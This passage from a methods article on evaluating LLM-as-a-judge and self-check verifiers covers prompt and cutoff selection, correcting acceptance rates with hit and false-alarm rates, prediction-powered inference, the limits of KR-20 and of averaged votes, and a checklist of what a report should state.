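The team should choose its prompt and cutoff on one half of the questions and measure the error rates on the other half, because the best-scoring of several prompts usually leads partly by luck. Suppose ten prompts all have the same true rates, accepting 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the team compares them on 50 answers of each kind. If their errors were independent, the best-scoring prompt's measured balanced accuracy would be about 6 points too high. Similar prompts share many errors, so the actual overestimate would be smaller.

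Arawjo uses eight prompts for a model that sorts support tickets to show how unreliable a very small comparison is. Picking the highest-scoring prompt on 20 tickets missed the best one 43% of the time. With 80 tickets, a proper statistical comparison ruled out the worst prompt 97% of the time, but it ruled out only about two of the other seven. Arawjo also warns that reading the test answers and adjusting the prompt by eye spoils the test just as formal tuning does.

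Accuracy is a poor basis for the choice because it can hide a change in the types of error. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which tested judging in general, adding long in-context material to the prompt only lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 96.0%. But the published shares imply that lenient errors fell from about 330 to 249 while strict errors rose from about 76 to 226.

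Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by H − F (Youden's J) or by balanced accuracy, which ranks judges in the same order. Neither measure depends on the proportion of answers that are right. In the 1,000-answer example, Prompt B has a higher J (0.47) than Prompt A (0.40). Either measure suits choosing a judge to compare models, but choosing a filter also requires considering how much harm each kind of error does.

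Switching from Prompt A to Prompt B avoids 90 false acceptances but adds 161 false rejections, so it is worthwhile if a false acceptance is at least 1.8 times as bad as a false rejection. If only 300 of the 1,000 answers were right, the switch would be worthwhile even if a false acceptance were only a third as bad as a false rejection.

When the model's scores are available, the team can also move the cutoff. Under the earlier assumptions of signal detection theory, the best criterion for a generator with accuracy p is:

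```
best c = ln( (1 − p)/p × cost of false acceptance / cost of false rejection ) / d'
```

With p at 0.7 and d' at 1.28, the best c is −0.66 if false acceptances and false rejections are equally bad, which is almost exactly Prompt A's c. Prompt B's c of +0.20 is best when a false acceptance is about three times as bad as a false rejection. The team can weight each type of error by how bad it is, try every cutoff on the first half of the sample, and keep the one with the lowest weighted error total.

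### Correcting the acceptance rate

The share of answers that pass a self-check is not the model's accuracy. Right answers contribute pH to it and wrong answers contribute (1 − p)F. Solving for p gives the correction:

```
acceptance rate = pH + (1 − p)F
p = (acceptance rate − F) / (H − F)

Prompt A: (0.780 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.280 / 0.40 = 0.70
Prompt B: (0.529 − 0.20) / (0.67 − 0.20) = 0.329 / 0.47 = 0.70
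```

The model accepts 78% of the answers under Prompt A and 53% under Prompt B, but correcting either rate gives the true accuracy of 70%. The correction estimates accuracy for the whole set and can't show which answers are right. Without it, Prompt A overstates the accuracy of any generator that is right less than 83% of the time, and Prompt B understates the accuracy of any that is right more than 38% of the time.

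Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges and add an interval that allows for uncertainty in H and F. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the interval comes from this variance, where a is the acceptance rate over n verdicts, and the labelled sample has w wrong and r right answers:

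```
variance = [ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/w + p²H(1 − H)/r ] / (H − F)²
```

With 1,000 verdicts and a separate labelled sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the estimate is 70%, plus or minus 14 points for Prompt A and 16 points for Prompt B. If the team instead marked 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the verdicts, the margin would be only about 6 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated when the verdicts do better. If H equals 1 − F, both must be at least about 85%, even with unlimited verdicts, and they must be higher if the generator's accuracy is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

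Lee, Zeng and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the acceptance rate there equals F, so the estimated accuracy is zero. With the same judge and a generator that is right two thirds of the time, 100 labels of each kind produce an interval about 16 points wide.

### When the correction breaks down

Dividing by H − F magnifies every error in the acceptance rate. An error of 2 points becomes 5 points with Prompt A, 20 points if H − F is 0.1 and 40 points if it is 0.05. If H equals F, the verdicts give no information about accuracy. The small models in Jin and colleagues' medical study had a balanced accuracy of 55.5%, so their H − F was 0.11, which multiplies errors by about nine.

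Too few labels can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. The labelled sample for the film catalogue had only three titles from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

A team may want to reuse old values of H and F to avoid marking more answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this works when the share of right answers changes but H and F do not. The correction is then most useful for a new batch that has verdicts but no labels. However, changing the questions or the generator often changes how easy the mistakes are to spot.

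Correcting two models' acceptance rates with the same H and F can make the comparison between them worse, as Fiedler (2026) found on biology questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Mistral Large judged the answers, and its H − F was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw acceptance rates put it 12.7 points behind. The correction put it 33 points behind, and the 95% interval was entirely on the wrong side of zero.

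In a self-check, replacing the generator also replaces the verifier, so there is even less reason to expect the error rates to stay the same. A team should measure H and F again after any change of model, subject or prompt.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, starts from the accuracy of a randomly chosen labelled sample and uses the verdicts only to refine it:

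```
estimate = accuracy on labelled answers
           + λ × (acceptance rate on the other answers − acceptance rate on labelled answers)
```

If the verifier accepts a larger share of the labelled answers than of the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample probably contains too many right answers, so the method lowers the estimate. When the verdicts are only weakly related to correctness, the weight λ is close to zero, so a poor verifier leaves the estimate near the labelled accuracy instead of pushing it to an extreme value.

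Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples even the basic version, with λ fixed at 1, is more precise than the correction using H and F. But it needs labeled answers from the same generator to the same kind of questions.

The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between verdicts and correctness. Arawjo gives a formula for how many labels the combined data are worth, when L of N answers have labels:

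```
effective labels = L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N))
```

For Prompt A, ρ² is about 0.20, so labeling 200 of 1,000 answers gives about the same precision as 237 labels would alone, and the margin of error shrinks only from 6.4 to 5.8 points. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2 for this purpose. Both prompts are just below 0.2, though Prompt B is still useful as a filter.

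Results on judging in general also vary. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the method corrected a judge's bias of about 13 points and gave intervals 16% to 20% narrower than labels alone, equivalent to roughly 40% to 55% more labels. But in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), adding verdicts to human ratings did not consistently improve precision, and the intervals became wider.

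### A reliability score that can't detect errors

Some teams without labels use reliability statistics from educational testing. One of these, KR-20, measures how consistently a test's yes-or-no items rank the people who take it. When a judge uses a checklist, each answer it judges is treated as a test-taker and each checklist line as a test item.

Zhu's September 2026 paper tested this on 210 short answers to 15 science questions, built so that the right verdict on every checklist point was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer contained each of ten points, and the software could read its verdicts on 180 answers. The model marked 10.4% of the missing points as present and 0.1% of the present points as missing. For example, it marked a refrigerator's expansion valve as present in an answer that never mentioned a valve.

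KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for perfect verdicts, so it couldn't distinguish a lenient judge from one that never erred. KR-20 also depends heavily on the answers being judged. When Zhu simulated a judge with the same overall error rate, making the answers more varied in quality raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

A judge's errors can also make it look consistent. If the real judge's errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47, but they clustered within answers and questions, which raised the coefficient. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores on two runs, so a test-retest coefficient would have been 1 regardless of how many verdicts were wrong.

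Zhu recommends calculating any coefficient such as KR-20 on the correct verdicts too, and reporting error rates for each checklist line. In this study, 5 of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. The study used one judge and artificial answers that the judge hadn't written, so its error rates are weak evidence about self-checks, but the argument against relying on KR-20 doesn't depend on them.

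### What averaging over wordings can fix

Searching for one ideal wording may be a waste of effort. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models judge text using five wordings of each prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 when they repeated a prompt unchanged, but averaged between 0.26 and 0.39 across wordings on four yes-or-no questions about dialogue. Kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same, so the low figures may exaggerate how much the wording changed the verdicts.

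No style of wording consistently produced more agreement. On three datasets, the original prompt ranked third or fourth of five in correlation with human scores, but the best wording's correlation was at most 0.02 higher.

Averaging the model's scores over several wordings is more promising. Each score's error has a part that all wordings share and a part specific to one wording. If the specific parts are independent, averaging over k wordings gives:

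```
error variance = shared variance + (wording-specific variance / k)
```

Averaging over five wordings cuts the second term to a fifth and leaves the first unchanged. If the model believes that Georgia produces the most peaches, it will tend to accept Georgia under all five wordings, and averaging won't change that. The average can also have a different criterion from any single wording, so the team needs to choose a new cutoff for it on labelled data.

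The same limit applies to votes. If the errors of k votes have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent votes:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)
```

With a correlation of 0.8, five wordings would count as only 1.2 independent votes, and adding more wordings could never raise that above 1.25. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 when Qwen3 models judged the same items repeatedly with one prompt. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

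Even different models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, and their votes provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Changing the prompt or the temperature made little difference. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent votes in agreement would have been right almost every time.

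Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. They recommend using labelled examples to find shared errors and choose the voting rule. Agreement alone is a poor substitute for labels. Lee and colleagues, who developed FUSE, found that an older label-free method that assumed independent errors did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings.

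### What a report must state

Missing details can make a result hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points. But their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict and didn't log how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

Unreadable replies also mattered in Zhu's study. With a pass mark of five out of ten, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were 92.8% accurate on the readable replies, but 79.5% accurate over all 210 if unreadable replies counted as errors.

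The following table combines recommendations from Arawjo, Fiedler, Yang and colleagues and Zhu with details specific to self-checks.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, date of use, temperature and reasoning setting, for both generating and checking |
| Prompts | The full text of both prompts, the permitted answers and their order, and whether the check ran in a fresh conversation |
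| Readout | The tokens or words counted, the cutoff, any voting rule, and the treatment of unreadable replies and refusals, with the number of each |
| Sample | The source of the questions, the method of sampling and marking, and the numbers of right and wrong answers |
| Selection | Every prompt and cutoff the team tried, and which data it used to choose among them |
| Error rates | The counts of right and wrong answers accepted and rejected, with intervals for H and F |
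| Stability | Repeat agreement, and separate results for each paraphrase, the reversed question and the swapped options |
| Correction | The raw acceptance rate, the method of correction, the corrected estimate with its interval, and the model and task that supplied H and F |
| Records | Every answer, label, raw reply and final verdict, so that others can apply a different readout |
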